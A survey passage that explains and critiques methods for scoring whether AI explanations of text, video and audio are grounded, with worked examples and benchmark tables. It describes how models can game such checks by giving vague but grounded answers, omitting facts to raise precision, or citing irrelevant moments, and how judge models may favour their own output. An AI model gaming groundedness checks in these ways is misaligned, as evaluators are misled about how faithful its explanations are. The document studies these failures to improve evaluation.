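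FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern. It splits a text into atomic facts, looks each one up in a source such as Wikipedia, and has a language model decide whether the source supports it. The score is a simple fraction:

score = supported claims / all claims

An explanation's score depends on the source its claims are checked against. The explanation of the whistling kettle scores 2/6 against the clip, which clearly supports only the claims about the whistle and the yellow curtains. If the source were Wikipedia, the claim about the boiling point of water would pass, and the other five would have nothing to match.

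Later designs follow the same steps with different components. They measure groundedness by checking claims against the document the model was given. Many also replace the large judge model with a small classifier that is trained only to recognise entailment and can run on a home computer.

### Splitting claims and repairing them

A checker that reads a long sentence whole may accept it because most of it is right. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives an example from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. Two claims about a gene variant describe the same two effects on nerve cells but differ on whether the variant delays or causes the loss of certain neurons. The checker accepted both claims when it read them whole. When the claims were split into parts, it still accepted the shared parts but rejected the false ending.

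To measure the benefit of splitting claims, Tran and colleagues ran the same checker on five collections of claims, using evidence retrieved for each claim. They compared unsplit claims, claims split by their own method, and claims split with FActScore's instructions.

| Accuracy | Unsplit | CREDENCE splitting | FActScore-style splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| PubHealth | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
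| LIAR-PLUS | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
| SciFact | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| CovidFact | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |

Splitting helped most on SciFact, where one sentence often contains two or three findings. It made almost no difference on FEVER, whose claims are mostly single facts. Splitting with FActScore's instructions gave lower accuracy than not splitting on three of the five collections.

The paper gives two conflicting rules for combining the verdicts on the parts of a claim. One takes the majority verdict, and the other rejects the whole claim if any part is refuted. The gene example works only under the stricter rule, because a majority vote would accept a claim with two true parts and one false one. Some of the gain on SciFact may therefore come from the rule rather than from splitting the claims.

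CREDENCE first instructs a language model to write one simple sentence per claim and keep every name, date and number. A grammar parser then flags compound claims, which still contain two statements, such as two clauses with separate subjects. It does not flag plain lists like "Paris and Berlin". In a manual check of 200 outputs, 94.2% of the claims the parser flagged were compound, and it found 89.5% of all compound claims. A program splits the flagged claims, and if problems remain, the language model tries once more. In about 4% of cases on one test set, this last step rejoined statements that the model had already separated.

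Splitting can also lose details that determine whether a claim is true. In examples that Tran and colleagues collected, FActScore-style splitting dropped the number from "1,000 years" and turned a report of what some people said they thought into a statement of what they believed. A source may support one of these claims but not the other.

A more serious loss for explanations is the causal link, which is the part their readers most want to know about. CREDENCE's instructions split "A because B" into two claims, A and B, and neither says that B caused A. Suppose a model writes that the woman got up because the kettle whistled. Even if she got up to answer the door, the checker would confirm that she got up and that the kettle whistled, and the explanation would get full marks.

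### Keeping the context

Once the claims are separate, each has to make sense on its own, as Rashkin and colleagues required of human checkers. Tran and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921. Splitting it at "and" leaves a second claim that begins with "He". A checker can't verify that claim alone, so CREDENCE replaces the pronoun with Einstein's name. A simple test for whether the split dropped any names would miss the problem, because "Albert Einstein" still appears in the first claim.

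When a sentence is split into separate claims, pronouns are easier to fix than missing circumstances, such as the time of an event. Another of their sentences says that a website failed because of a database crash at 09:18 UTC. After splitting, the claim that the website went offline no longer includes a time, so a source describing an outage on a different day would seem to support it.

A model that rewrites a claim to tidy it up may also correct it. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, therefore tell their model to copy claims word for word, including any that look wrong. This preserves the mistakes that the checker is supposed to find, but it can also leave pronouns separated from the names they refer to. The researchers report that these pronouns are the main bottleneck in their system and lead to false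 contradictions.

### Subtracting contradiction from support

To find relevant evidence, the detector HallDetect cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 roughly equal parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages. The passages vary in length because some claims need evidence from several paragraphs, while others depend on a single sentence that is easy to miss in a long passage.

A classifier called DeBERTa then compares the claim with every passage. For each pair it gives three probabilities, which add up to 1: that the passage entails the claim, that it contradicts the claim, and that it does neither. HallDetect keeps the highest entailment probability and the highest contradiction probability, which may come from different passages, and subtracts one from the other:

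score(claim) = highest *P*(entailment) − highest *P*(contradiction)

The source in the paper's worked example is a news story in which a city council approves a transport plan, the mayor praises it, and a council member votes against it. A model's summary of the story contains three claims. The probabilities are illustrative, not measured.

| Claim in the summary | Best support | Best contradiction | Score |
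|---|---|---|---|
| The council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line | 0.93 | 0.04 | +0.89 |
| The mayor opposed the expansion | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.68 |
| The new stations will have underground parking | 0.06 | 0.21 | −0.15 |

The large negative score for the claim about the mayor comes from the sentence in which she praises the plan. The claim about parking scores close to zero because the story never mentions parking, so the checker finds little support and little contradiction. A reviewer can look up the passages behind each score without rereading the whole story.

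To combine *n* claim scores, HallDetect uses a geometric mean:

hallucination score = 1 − (score₁ × score₂ × … × scoreₙ)^(1/*n*)

If any claim scores zero or less, the response's hallucination score is 1. HallDetect flags every response with a hallucination score of at least 0.5, so a single claim with more contradiction than support is enough to get a response flagged.

The rule is less strict about claims that the source doesn't address. Suppose one such claim scores 0.05 and every other claim scores 0.9. In a response with three claims, the geometric mean is about 0.34 and the hallucination score is 0.66, so HallDetect flags the response. In a response with ten claims, the mean rises to about 0.67 and the hallucination score drops to 0.33, so HallDetect doesn't flag it. If the unaddressed claim had scored −0.01, HallDetect would have flagged both responses. HallDetect can therefore miss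 an invented detail in a long explanation, as can the human annotators who judge by overall impression.

Oukelmoun and colleagues tested HallDetect on news summaries that people had labelled, using three small models to extract the claims. It found between 96% and 100% of the summaries with unsupported content, but only 58% to 64% of its flags were correct. DeBERTa, given the whole article and the whole summary at once, found only 52% of these summaries, but 83% of its flags were correct. HallDetect both splits the summary into claims and searches through passages, so the comparison can't show which step made the difference.

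On summaries of dialogue, only about one in five of HallDetect's flags was correct. Part of the reason may be that HallDetect takes the highest contradiction probability from as many as 31 passages. This gives the classifier many chances to make a mistake, and one confident mistake can be enough to flag the response.

Fair inferences are another likely source of false alarms. A written description of the kettle clip might record that the woman walks towards the whistling kettle. That wouldn't strictly entail that she means to take it off the heat, so a strict classifier would probably label that claim "neither", along with the claim about the barking dog. HallDetect's formula can't separate a sensible inference from an invention, and Oukelmoun and colleagues don't measure how often it confuses them. Large judge models seem to have the same difficulty, based on the general remarks on which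 Perez's annotator and judge model disagreed.

### One verdict for the whole response

FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, does not split responses into separate claims. Each test gives a model a document of up to about 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary or a question, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. The requests were written to avoid tasks that need mathematics or expert knowledge, so most failures should come from not sticking to the document.

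*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. Each judge reads the document and the response and gives a single verdict. A response passes only if the document or the request supports every claim that needs support. The score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over the two judges.

A model could do well on this test by giving answers that contain little information. If asked why a company's revenue fell, it could answer that the company had faced challenges, which is grounded but too vague to be useful. The judges therefore also decide whether each response properly addresses the request, and a response that doesn't counts as a failure.

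Google DeepMind (2025) announced the results on 9 December 2025. These are some of the scores for grounding:

| Model | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | ±2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | ±2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | ±2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | ±3.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | ±2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% | ±2.2 |

Newer models did not always do better. Gemini 3 Pro came first in the full FACTS suite, which also tests memory, web search and images, but scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led in grounding with 76.17%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko that follows the leaderboard. That score is just within the margin of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro's earlier score.

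Scores from the original benchmark are not comparable because three other models acted as judges. When Google DeepMind (2024) launched the benchmark, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%.

The judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

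| | Passed, of 252 that people rated grounded | Passed, of 68 that people rated ungrounded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 22 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about half of the ungrounded responses, and GPT-5 accepted about a third. GPT-5 also rejected 69 responses that people had accepted. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human rating 76% of the time, and GPT-5 72%. A judge that accepted every response would have agreed 79% of the time, because most of the responses were grounded.

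Cheng and colleagues instead chose the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge recognises grounded and ungrounded responses. Both judges scored about 65, while a judge that passed everything would get 44. So the judges can tell grounded from ungrounded responses to some extent, but their verdicts on individual responses are unreliable.

Their errors also shift the overall score. People passed 79% of these 320 responses, while the two judges passed an average of 70%. If the judges are equally harsh on the leaderboard, the models there are better grounded than their scores suggest. But the harshness may vary between models, and the published margins of error probably don't allow for it. Both judges are also on the leaderboard, where they rank second and third for grounding. Cheng and colleagues used two judges because models tend to favour their own output, but averaging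 reduces this bias without removing it.

### Counting what an explanation leaves out

The check for useless responses gives a yes or no, so it can't measure how much a response omits. For most documents, nobody has a full list of the facts that a good answer should include. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (Santillana, 2026) avoids this problem by using Formula 1 racing, where timing data record what every car did.

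Fixed rules turn the data into facts about each decision. For a driver's tyre strategy, the facts are the number of stops, the laps on which they happened, the changes of tyre type and the finishing position. In an undercut, a driver stops for new tyres before a rival, hoping to gain time, and in an overcut the driver stops after the rival. For both moves, the facts are the lap on which each driver stopped, the type of move, whether it worked and how much time it gained.

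The benchmark has 7,253 such decisions from 157 races, with requests in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Santillana gave six leading models the data for a sample of 207 decisions and asked them to explain each one. A language model extracted the claims from their explanations, and a program compared these with the facts. This gives two scores:

precision = supported claims / all claims made

recall = relevant facts correctly stated / all relevant facts

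In one example, GPT-5.4 mini explains an overcut by Max Verstappen on George Russell. The checker found eight claims and confirmed six, including the laps on which the two drivers stopped. It marked one as contradicted because the model wrote that the move had failed when, according to the data, it had worked. Precision is 6/8, or 0.75.

The paper doesn't give the recall for this explanation, so the recall figures here are invented. If the data contain ten relevant facts and the six supported claims each state a different one, recall is 6/10. If a second model writes only that Verstappen stopped on lap 12, and that is one of the ten facts, its precision is 1/1 but its recall is 1/10. Precision and recall are usually combined using their harmonic mean, the F1 score: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

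| | Supported claims | Precision | Recall (invented) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini's explanation | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| One true sentence | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

If we rank by precision alone, the single sentence comes first, even though it explains nothing. The model that attempted an explanation made a serious mistake about the outcome, but a reader would still learn more from its explanation.

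The real results for English and Portuguese show the same problem in a milder form:

| Model | Precision (English) | Recall | F1 score | Precision (Portuguese) | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.897 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 0.815 | 0.844 | 0.829 |
| grok-4.3 | 0.878 | 0.838 | 0.858 | 0.887 | 0.462 | 0.608 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.861 | 0.528 | 0.654 | 0.886 | 0.511 | 0.648 |
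| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.824 | 0.469 | 0.598 | 0.855 | 0.483 | 0.617 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.820 | 0.420 | 0.555 | 0.850 | 0.493 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.818 | 0.763 | 0.790 | 0.855 | 0.495 | 0.627 |

In Santillana, precision hardly separates the six models. It stays between 0.80 and 0.90 in all three languages, while recall ranges from 0.42 to 0.84. Ranked by precision alone, DeepSeek-V3.2 would come last in English, although it states far more of the relevant facts than three of the models above it. This finding is more reliable than Santillana's headline result, that the most precise model, grok-4.3, ranks last once recall counts. The headline result holds only in Portuguese, where grok-4.3 leads on precision by 0.001 and comes last on the F1 score by 0.009. In English it has the best F1 score.

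Santillana tested whether the models were brief only because nobody had asked them for more. It asked five of them, in English, to state every fact that the data supported. Average recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. The paper concludes that the original prompt did not cause the brevity, but oddly, recall for grok-4.3 dropped from 0.84 to 0.27 when it was told to leave nothing out. Santillana also reports that failed calls to the model that extracts claims could silently count as zero, and that this reversed a ranking until a second scoring corrected it. A similar fault could explain a drop as large as grok-4.3's, so the test is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion.

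In a second experiment, with American weather forecasts, precision and F1 score also produced different rankings. The difference was smaller because a weather record contains few facts to omit.

The checker can also miss invented details, which a groundedness check most needs to catch. It extracts only the kinds of claims on its list, such as laps, tyres and positions. One model had to explain how a driver held off a rival for two laps. The data named both drivers and noted that the move protected a teammate, but didn't name the teammate. The model called the teammate Verstappen and added that the move had swung the title fight. Neither detail was in the data, but the list has no category for them, so the explanation got a perfect precision score.

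Small models that Santillana trained on template-written explanations reached F1 scores of about 0.98, well above every leading model. The templates state the facts on the list, so a model can score almost perfectly by repeating them. The score measures how completely an explanation reports those facts, which is not quite the same as how well it explains why the team made its decision.

Deleting doubtful claims is another way to raise precision. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model running on a laptop write research briefs with citations. Removing the claims that failed an automatic check raised the share of supported claims from 0.44 to 0.69. But the briefs then cited only 27% of the papers they should have cited, down from 39%.

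Where no complete data exist, people can list the facts to check against. For the image test in the FACTS suite, annotators listed facts and marked those a good answer must include. Gemini 3 Pro covered these essential facts more often than GPT-5.1 (68.4% against 58.3%) but avoided contradictions less often (57.3% against 65.0%).

### When two checkers disagree

Chaganti also ran two checkers on the same 9,226 claims from the briefs to see whether each cited source supported its claim. One was a DeBERTa classifier like the one in HallDetect, and the other was HHEM, a model built to detect ungrounded text. DeBERTa marked 51.2% of the claims as supported, and HHEM marked 52.1%.

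The two checkers gave opposite verdicts on about 2,300 individual claims. They agreed on 74.9% of claims, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so Cohen's kappa was only 0.50. Their totals match only because the disagreements nearly cancel out, with each checker accepting over a thousand claims that the other rejected. Chaganti did not compare either checker with human labels for these briefs, so nobody knows which was right more often.

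Averages over many claims are more reliable than verdicts on single claims. When the model could read 1,500 characters of each retrieved source instead of 400, the share of supported claims rose from 0.45 to 0.58 as measured by DeBERTa and from 0.44 to 0.61 as measured by HHEM. Smaller differences depend on the checker. With 1,500 characters per source, the gap between briefs based on the right papers and briefs based on whatever the search returned was 0.001 with DeBERTa and 0.038 with HHEM.

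The cutoff for counting a claim as supported also affects the groundedness score. Chaganti required an entailment probability of at least 0.5. For the briefs written from 1,500 characters of each retrieved source, lowering the cutoff to 0.3 raises the share of supported claims to 67%, and raising it to 0.7 lowers the share to 49%. A groundedness score therefore means little without the name of the checker and the cutoff.

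## Automatic checking of claims against video and audio

A program can check a claim against a document by comparing two pieces of text, but checking one against a video or audio recording requires a person or a model to watch or listen to it first. Some methods use a model for this step, and that model may make the same mistakes as the one that wrote the explanation. Others rely on descriptions written by people, which are never complete.

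### Citing the seconds that support a claim

In the MuRGAt benchmark, Wan and colleagues make the model state where its evidence is. Each sentence that reports something in the video must end with a citation such as "(audio, 0:42–0:46)", and the checker looks only at the cited seconds. The check has three steps:

1. Gemini 3 Pro picks out the verifiable sentences, which describe something that a viewer could see or hear. It sets aside general knowledge and pure reasoning, such as "Therefore, Option A is correct."
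2. Gemini 3 Flash replaces pronouns with names and splits each cited sentence into atomic claims. Each claim normally keeps all of the sentence's citations.
3. Gemini 2.5 Flash examines the cited segments and decides whether, taken together, they entail the claim. If they do, it also decides which of them the claim needs.

The results go into these formulas:

coverage = verifiable sentences with a citation / all verifiable sentences

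citation recall = claims that their cited segments fully support / all claims in cited sentences

citation precision = relevant citations / all citations, counted separately for each claim

MuRGAt score = coverage × F1

As in the motor-racing test, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

One of the paper's examples is a sentence stating that a physics video defines the convention that "repulsive forces are positive" on the graph. The sentence cites the audio from 0:42 to 0:46 and the picture at 0:45. It contains two claims: that repulsive forces are positive, and that the video defines a convention. The cited segments support both, so recall is 2/2. The first claim needs both segments but the second needs only the audio, so three of the four claim-citation pairs are relevant, and precision is 0.75. F1 is then 1.5 / 1.75, or about 0.86.

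Now suppose that the explanation has one other verifiable sentence, which has no citation. Coverage is 1/2 and the score drops to 0.43, even though the checker found support for every claim it examined.

The score therefore measures how well a model documents its claims, which is a stricter test than groundedness. In another example, Gemini 3 Pro quotes a singer introducing a song and cites 0:06. It gets no credit because the words last a second and a half and run past the cited moment. Gemini 2.5 Flash cites 0:06–0:07 for nearly the same quotation and passes. A low score can come from missing or careless citations as well as from invented claims.

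### High accuracy, low grounding

Wan and colleagues had two annotators label 80 responses, which four models gave to the same 20 questions. Ten questions came from WorldSense, which mostly tests recognition of sights and sounds, and ten from Video-MMMU, which asks about educational videos full of figures and graphs. The annotators agreed on 73.7% of claims about whether the claim was verifiable, and on 86.1% about whether the citations supported it. These are the results for Video-MMMU, with the product of coverage and F1 added:

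| Model | Coverage | F1 | Coverage × F1 | Reported score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.7 | 34.7 | 20.7 | 16.3 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.1 | 42.1 | 24.0 | 21.8 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 45.0 | 34.7 | 15.6 | 21.8 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35.9 | 22.9 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 67.4 |

Gemini 3 Pro has by far the highest accuracy, at 86.0%, but a grounding score of only 16.3. On WorldSense the gap is much smaller, with an accuracy of 60.0% and a grounding score of 49.7.

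The reported scores differ from the products of the column averages, which we would expect if each response is scored before averaging. For example, if one response has a coverage of 1.0 and an F1 of 0.8, and another has 0.2 for both, their scores are 0.80 and 0.04, which average 0.42. The product of the column averages is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

The row for Qwen3-Omni-Thinking still looks wrong. Its score is 6 points above the product, while the other three models score between 2 and 5 points below it. Its score of 21.8 is also identical to Gemini 2.5 Flash's, and the most likely explanation is a copying error. The F1 column is also doubtful, because each model has the same precision on both datasets to one decimal place, which suggests that Wan and colleagues calculated precision for the two datasets together.

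The accuracy and the grounding score can't come from the same questions either, since no model can get 86.0% of ten questions right. Wan and colleagues' larger experiment gives a fairer comparison. It automatically scored responses to 100 other questions from the two datasets. On Video-MMMU, Gemini 3 Pro again had an accuracy of 86.0%, but its grounding score was 41.8. Gemini 3 Flash had the same accuracy and a grounding score of 56.9. So models with equal accuracy can differ a lot in how well they cite their evidence, but the gap between the accuracy of 86.0% and the grounding score of 16.3 is probably exaggerated.

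The difference between 16.3 and 41.8 may come from the choice of questions, since there were only ten, or from a lenient checker. Wan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.84 between the automatic and human scores, but this doesn't rule out leniency, because a checker that added 20 points to every response would have the same correlation. The correlation is 0.97 for coverage, which the checker can work out from the text alone, but only 0.65 for citation precision and 0.59 for citation recall, which depend on the video. Even so, the method is much better than asking Gemini 3 Pro to rate a whole response from 1 to 5, which gave a correlation of 0.35.

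### The effect of forced citation and longer thinking

Wan and colleagues conclude that requiring a model to cite evidence often lowers its accuracy somewhat on WorldSense and often raises it on Video-MMMU, but their figures show a weaker pattern. Of eight models, accuracy fell for five and rose for three on WorldSense, and fell for four and rose for four on Video-MMMU. The largest change was a rise from 51% to 60% for Qwen3-VL-Thinking, which can't process sound. Most of the other changes are too small to mean much with so few questions.

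A model can also answer first and add its citations in a second pass. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's grounding score on WorldSense from 51.7 to 65.2 but lowered it on Video-MMMU from 41.8 to 36.9. The first version of one explanation of an electrical circuit had a single correct citation, to an oscilloscope reading at 3:45. The second pass kept that citation and added three more, which linked the words "circuit", "steady state" and "current" to earlier moments that did not show the result.

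In another approach, the model writes a short program that locates segments, describes each one, and reasons only from those descriptions. On WorldSense, four versions of this approach raised Gemini 3 Flash's grounding score by an average of 9.6 points but lowered its accuracy by an average of 7.4 points.

Raising the thinking setting from the lowest to the highest tested lowered Gemini 3 Flash's score on WorldSense from 69.7 to 64.4 but raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 45.6 to 51.7. On Video-MMMU, Flash's score hardly changed and Pro's rose from 32.4 to 41.8. Almost all of Pro's gain on Video-MMMU came from citing evidence for more of its sentences, which raised coverage from 50.0% to 63.4%. The citations were hardly more accurate, with F1 rising by only one point.

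### Comparing a caption with a human one

Citation recall covers only the claims a model makes, so it doesn't measure what the model left out. *ARGUS* (Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues) measures omissions as well as invented details. It uses 500 videos that average 26 seconds, with human captions that average 477 words. A model describes each video, and GPT-4o then compares that description with the human caption without seeing the video.

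GPT-4o classifies each sentence of the model's caption as a summary, a visual description or an action. It then checks whether the human caption entails the sentence, and notes which human sentence supports it. An unsupported sentence gets a penalty of 1, whether the human caption contradicts it or just doesn't mention it. A supported sentence gets no penalty, except that each pair of actions in the wrong order adds 0.1. If GPT-4o matches one action to the wrong part of the human caption, many pairs could seem out of order. An algorithm can therefore give a badly misplaced action a single penalty of 1 instead, and it keeps the lowest total.

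Long captions have more room for errors, so Rawal and colleagues divide the total by the highest cost they calculate for the caption:

hallucination cost = total cost / [(*n* − *d*) + 0.1 × *d*(*d* − 1)/2]

Here *n* is the number of sentences and *d* is the number of supported actions. For example, a caption of ten sentences might have three that are unsupported, three supported descriptions and four supported actions, two of which are in the wrong order. The total cost is 3.1 and the divisor is 6 + 0.6 = 6.6, so the hallucination cost is 47%, even though only 30% of the sentences are unsupported. Supported actions add little to the divisor, so the hallucination cost is not the share of invented sentences, although Rawal and colleagues sometimes describe it that way.

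To get the omission cost, they swap the two captions and ask whether the model's caption entails each human sentence. Most of the 23 models tested omitted more than they invented. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest hallucination cost, at 41%, and an omission cost of about 60%. One version of LLaVA-Next-Video had a hallucination cost nearly as low, at 45%, but an omission cost of 85%, so it seems to have avoided errors partly by leaving things out. These models are now old, but Santillana found the same problem in newer ones.

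In a smaller test of 50 videos, giving the models more frames reduced omissions for every model but did not always reduce inventions. Qwen2.5-VL's inventions fell at first but rose again when it received 64 frames.

People who checked GPT-4o's judgements agreed with 91% of them, and four other judge models ranked the systems in much the same order. The human caption is a bigger problem, because the method treats it as a full record of the video. If the person who described the kettle clip did not mention the yellow curtains, the method would penalise a model that correctly mentioned them as much as one that invented a dog.

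### Scoring explanations of sound

Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, score explanations of recordings without human captions or a large judge model. Their method, ARIA-Rubrics, has the model write its chain of thought in four parts. The perception part lists the sounds and describes them, and the analysis, reasoning and answer follow. The final score is the average of six measures:

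| Measure | What it calculates | Uses the recording |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustic grounding | How closely the listed sounds match the recording | Yes |
| Coherence | How similar in meaning neighbouring parts are | No |
| Chain coverage | How specific and informative each part is, as rated by a small language model | No |
| Step causality | Whether each part makes the correct answer easier for a small language model to predict | No |
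| Reasoning progress | How strongly each part entails the next | No |
| Audio vocabulary | How close the words are to a list of 417 terms for sounds | No |

Acoustic grounding uses CLAP, a model trained to turn recordings and phrases into lists of numbers so that a sound and its description get similar lists. If the model lists *n* sounds, the formula is

acoustic grounding = [similarity(sound₁, recording) + … + similarity(soundₙ, recording)] / *n*

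Suppose a model lists a kettle whistle and a barking dog for the kettle clip, and CLAP gives them similarities of 0.5 and 0.1 (invented numbers). The grounding score would be 0.30.

Similarity is weaker evidence than entailment because a similarity of 0.3 doesn't establish whether the sound is there, while an entailment check gives a verdict on a claim. Even the best of the nine models averaged only 0.43 on MMAR, a benchmark of 1,000 questions about speech, music and other sounds. The formula also compares only the names of the sounds with the recording as a whole, so a model's grounding score does not change if it lists the right sounds but describes their order or number incorrectly.

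Li and colleagues tested whether generic words could get high scores. Replacing every entry in GPT-4o's lists of sounds with "music" lowered the score from 0.395 to 0.175, and replacing every entry with "speech" lowered it to 0.094. But when they replaced a random half of the entries with these words, the score fell only to 0.350. The other results suggest a score of about 0.26, so the program may have replaced fewer than half the entries in short lists. Either way, a list with many wrong entries can score only slightly lower than the original.

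Only one of the six measures depends on the recording, so a model can mishear the evidence and still score well with a fluent explanation. One MMAR question asks which region a speaker's pronunciation of "bottle of water" might come from, and the answer is India. AudSemThinker identifies an Indian accent and answers correctly, but its explanation gets a low score because the reasoning mostly repeats that observation. Qwen2.5-Omni reports standard English with no regional accent and answers "United States", yet its explanation gets a high score. Li and colleagues consider its observation and logic sound and attribute the error to a lack of knowledge, but the model missed the accent, which is the evidence in the recording.

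To validate the method, the researchers asked people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.671 with the human ratings. Acoustic grounding alone reached 0.563, and none of the other five measures had a statistically significant correlation. The paper gives the size of the study as 45 people and 450 explanations in one place and as 9 people and 90 explanations in another. The smaller figures fit the design, which had ten explanations from each of nine models. Most of the reported significance levels match a calculation on 18 points, probably the averages of nine models on two benchmarks. If so, the correlations show how well the method ranks models but provide little evidence of how well it judges a single explanation.

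*The Interspeech 2026 Audio Reasoning Challenge* (2026) introduced MMAR-Rubrics, which uses human reasoning as the reference for judging explanations. According to *Audio-Cogito* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro turns the reference reasoning for each MMAR question into five criteria, and GPT-4o decides which of them an explanation meets. *Multi-Source Evidence Fusion for Audio Question Answering* (2026) states that an explanation scores zero if the answer is wrong.

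This rule mixes accuracy with explanation quality. If a model answers 80% of the questions correctly and its explanations for those meet four criteria out of five on average, it scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A model with 64% accuracy and perfect explanations gets the same score. In *Audio-Mind* (2026), a system that analyses recordings in separate stages scored 66.5%, compared with 59.6% for Qwen3.5-Omni. The staged system may have explained its answers better or answered more questions correctly. *Audio-Cogito* adds a second score that averages over correct answers only, which separates explanation quality from accuracy.

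The criteria cover the key steps that a good explanation should contain, so they measure something closer to recall than precision. An explanation could meet all five and still mention a sound that isn't in the recording. ARIA-Rubrics could lower the grounding score for that error, but it has no human description of what the recording contains.

### Yes-or-no questions

Many benchmarks avoid these difficulties by not scoring explanations. *AVHBench* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,302 yes-or-no questions about 2,136 videos, almost half of which have a soundtrack from another video. Some questions test whether a model wrongly reports seeing a bird that can only be heard, or hearing a car that can only be seen. Others test whether it can tell if the picture and sound match. Human annotators verified the answers, so scoring needs no judge model.

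The six models tested did little better than guessing. Video-LLaMA answered "yes" to almost every question, and since half the correct answers are "yes", its accuracy was about 50%. On the matching task, always answering "yes" gave it an F1 score of 66.7, higher than the 64.6 of OneLLM, which got 60.1% of the answers right. For such tests, accuracy and the share of "yes" answers are more informative than F1.

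Several models did better when they received only the video or only the audio, whichever the question was about. PandaGPT's accuracy on questions about visible objects rose from 58.5% to 65.0% without the soundtrack, so the sound was apparently causing errors.

A model may answer such questions well but write poor descriptions, or the reverse. Kim and colleagues had the same six models write captions, which GPT-4 scored for accuracy. ChatBridge's captions scored highest, at 4.69, although it answered only 32.8% of the questions about sounds correctly. After Video-LLaMA was trained on questions of this kind and its sound input was better aligned with its language model, its accuracy on those questions rose from 50.2% to 77.3%. Its caption score rose from 2.29 to 3.82, still below ChatBridge's.

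Rawal and colleagues give a simpler example, in which LLaVA-OneVision correctly confirmed that a clip shows one chameleon, then described two in a caption. They also point out that a model can sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the question. On a subset of another yes-or-no benchmark, GPT-4o answered 32.5% of paired questions correctly without the video, compared with 25% by chance.

Yes-or-no tests are easy to run and score, and they are useful for finding a known weakness, such as inventing sounds for visible objects. But someone has to think of each error in advance. For example, a question about the dog in the kettle clip would not reveal that the model had wrongly said the woman was at the sink.

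### Explaining why a video looks fake

Claims about small visual flaws are especially hard to check. *VidGuard-R1* (Park, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to decide whether a video is real or AI-generated and to explain its verdict by pointing to motion, lighting, texture or violations of physics. The best version's verdict was right for 84% to 86% of the team's own test videos.

The explanations the model learned from are weak evidence. A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote them after the researchers told it whether each video was real. Without being told, it classified only about 55% of the videos correctly, where guessing would give 50%, so it was often arguing for a verdict it would not have reached itself. The next stage of training based rewards on the smaller model's verdict, without checking whether the flaws it described were in the video.

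Park and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate the explanations from 1 to 10. The untrained model averaged 5.8 and 5.6 on videos from two generators, and the best trained version averaged 8.3 and 8.5. But GPT-4.1 mini classified only about 55% of the videos correctly as real or generated, so it is poorly suited to confirming details such as a shadow moving in an impossible way. Its ratings may mostly reflect how plausible the explanations are.

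The researchers also asked five people to assess explanations for 20 generated videos that the model had identified correctly. The explanation matched the model's verdict in 89% of cases, but a matching explanation could still describe the video inaccurately. The average quality rating was 3.9 out of 5. The raters gave low scores mainly to explanations that cited subtle flaws in texture, which they found hard to see. The ratings don't show whether those flaws were real. Park and colleagues warn that the explanations may contain hallucinations and should carry a disclaimer.

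### When the checker mishears

The same problem affects MuRGAt, whose final step needs a model that can process video and sound. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model used for this step, reached an F1 of 72.9 against the annotators' labels, while the two Qwen3-Omni models scored below 60. Wan and colleagues agreed with 47 of 50 randomly chosen verdicts when they checked the evidence themselves, but the annotators' labels are a better test because there are more of them.

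Checking many claims partly cancels out a checker's random mistakes, but not the mistakes it shares with the model it is checking. If a checker invents sounds for muted videos, as most of the models tested by Wen and colleagues did, it will infer the thud of a falling skateboarder just as the first model did, and confirm the claim even though neither model received the sound.

Wan and colleagues tested whether their Gemini-based checker favours Gemini's own output. It ranked the four models in the same order as the human labels did, which is some evidence against favouritism but doesn't rule out errors that affect all four. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.2 in the first two steps lowered the correlation with human judgments. Gemini still examined the video, so this change couldn't test for shared mistakes of perception.

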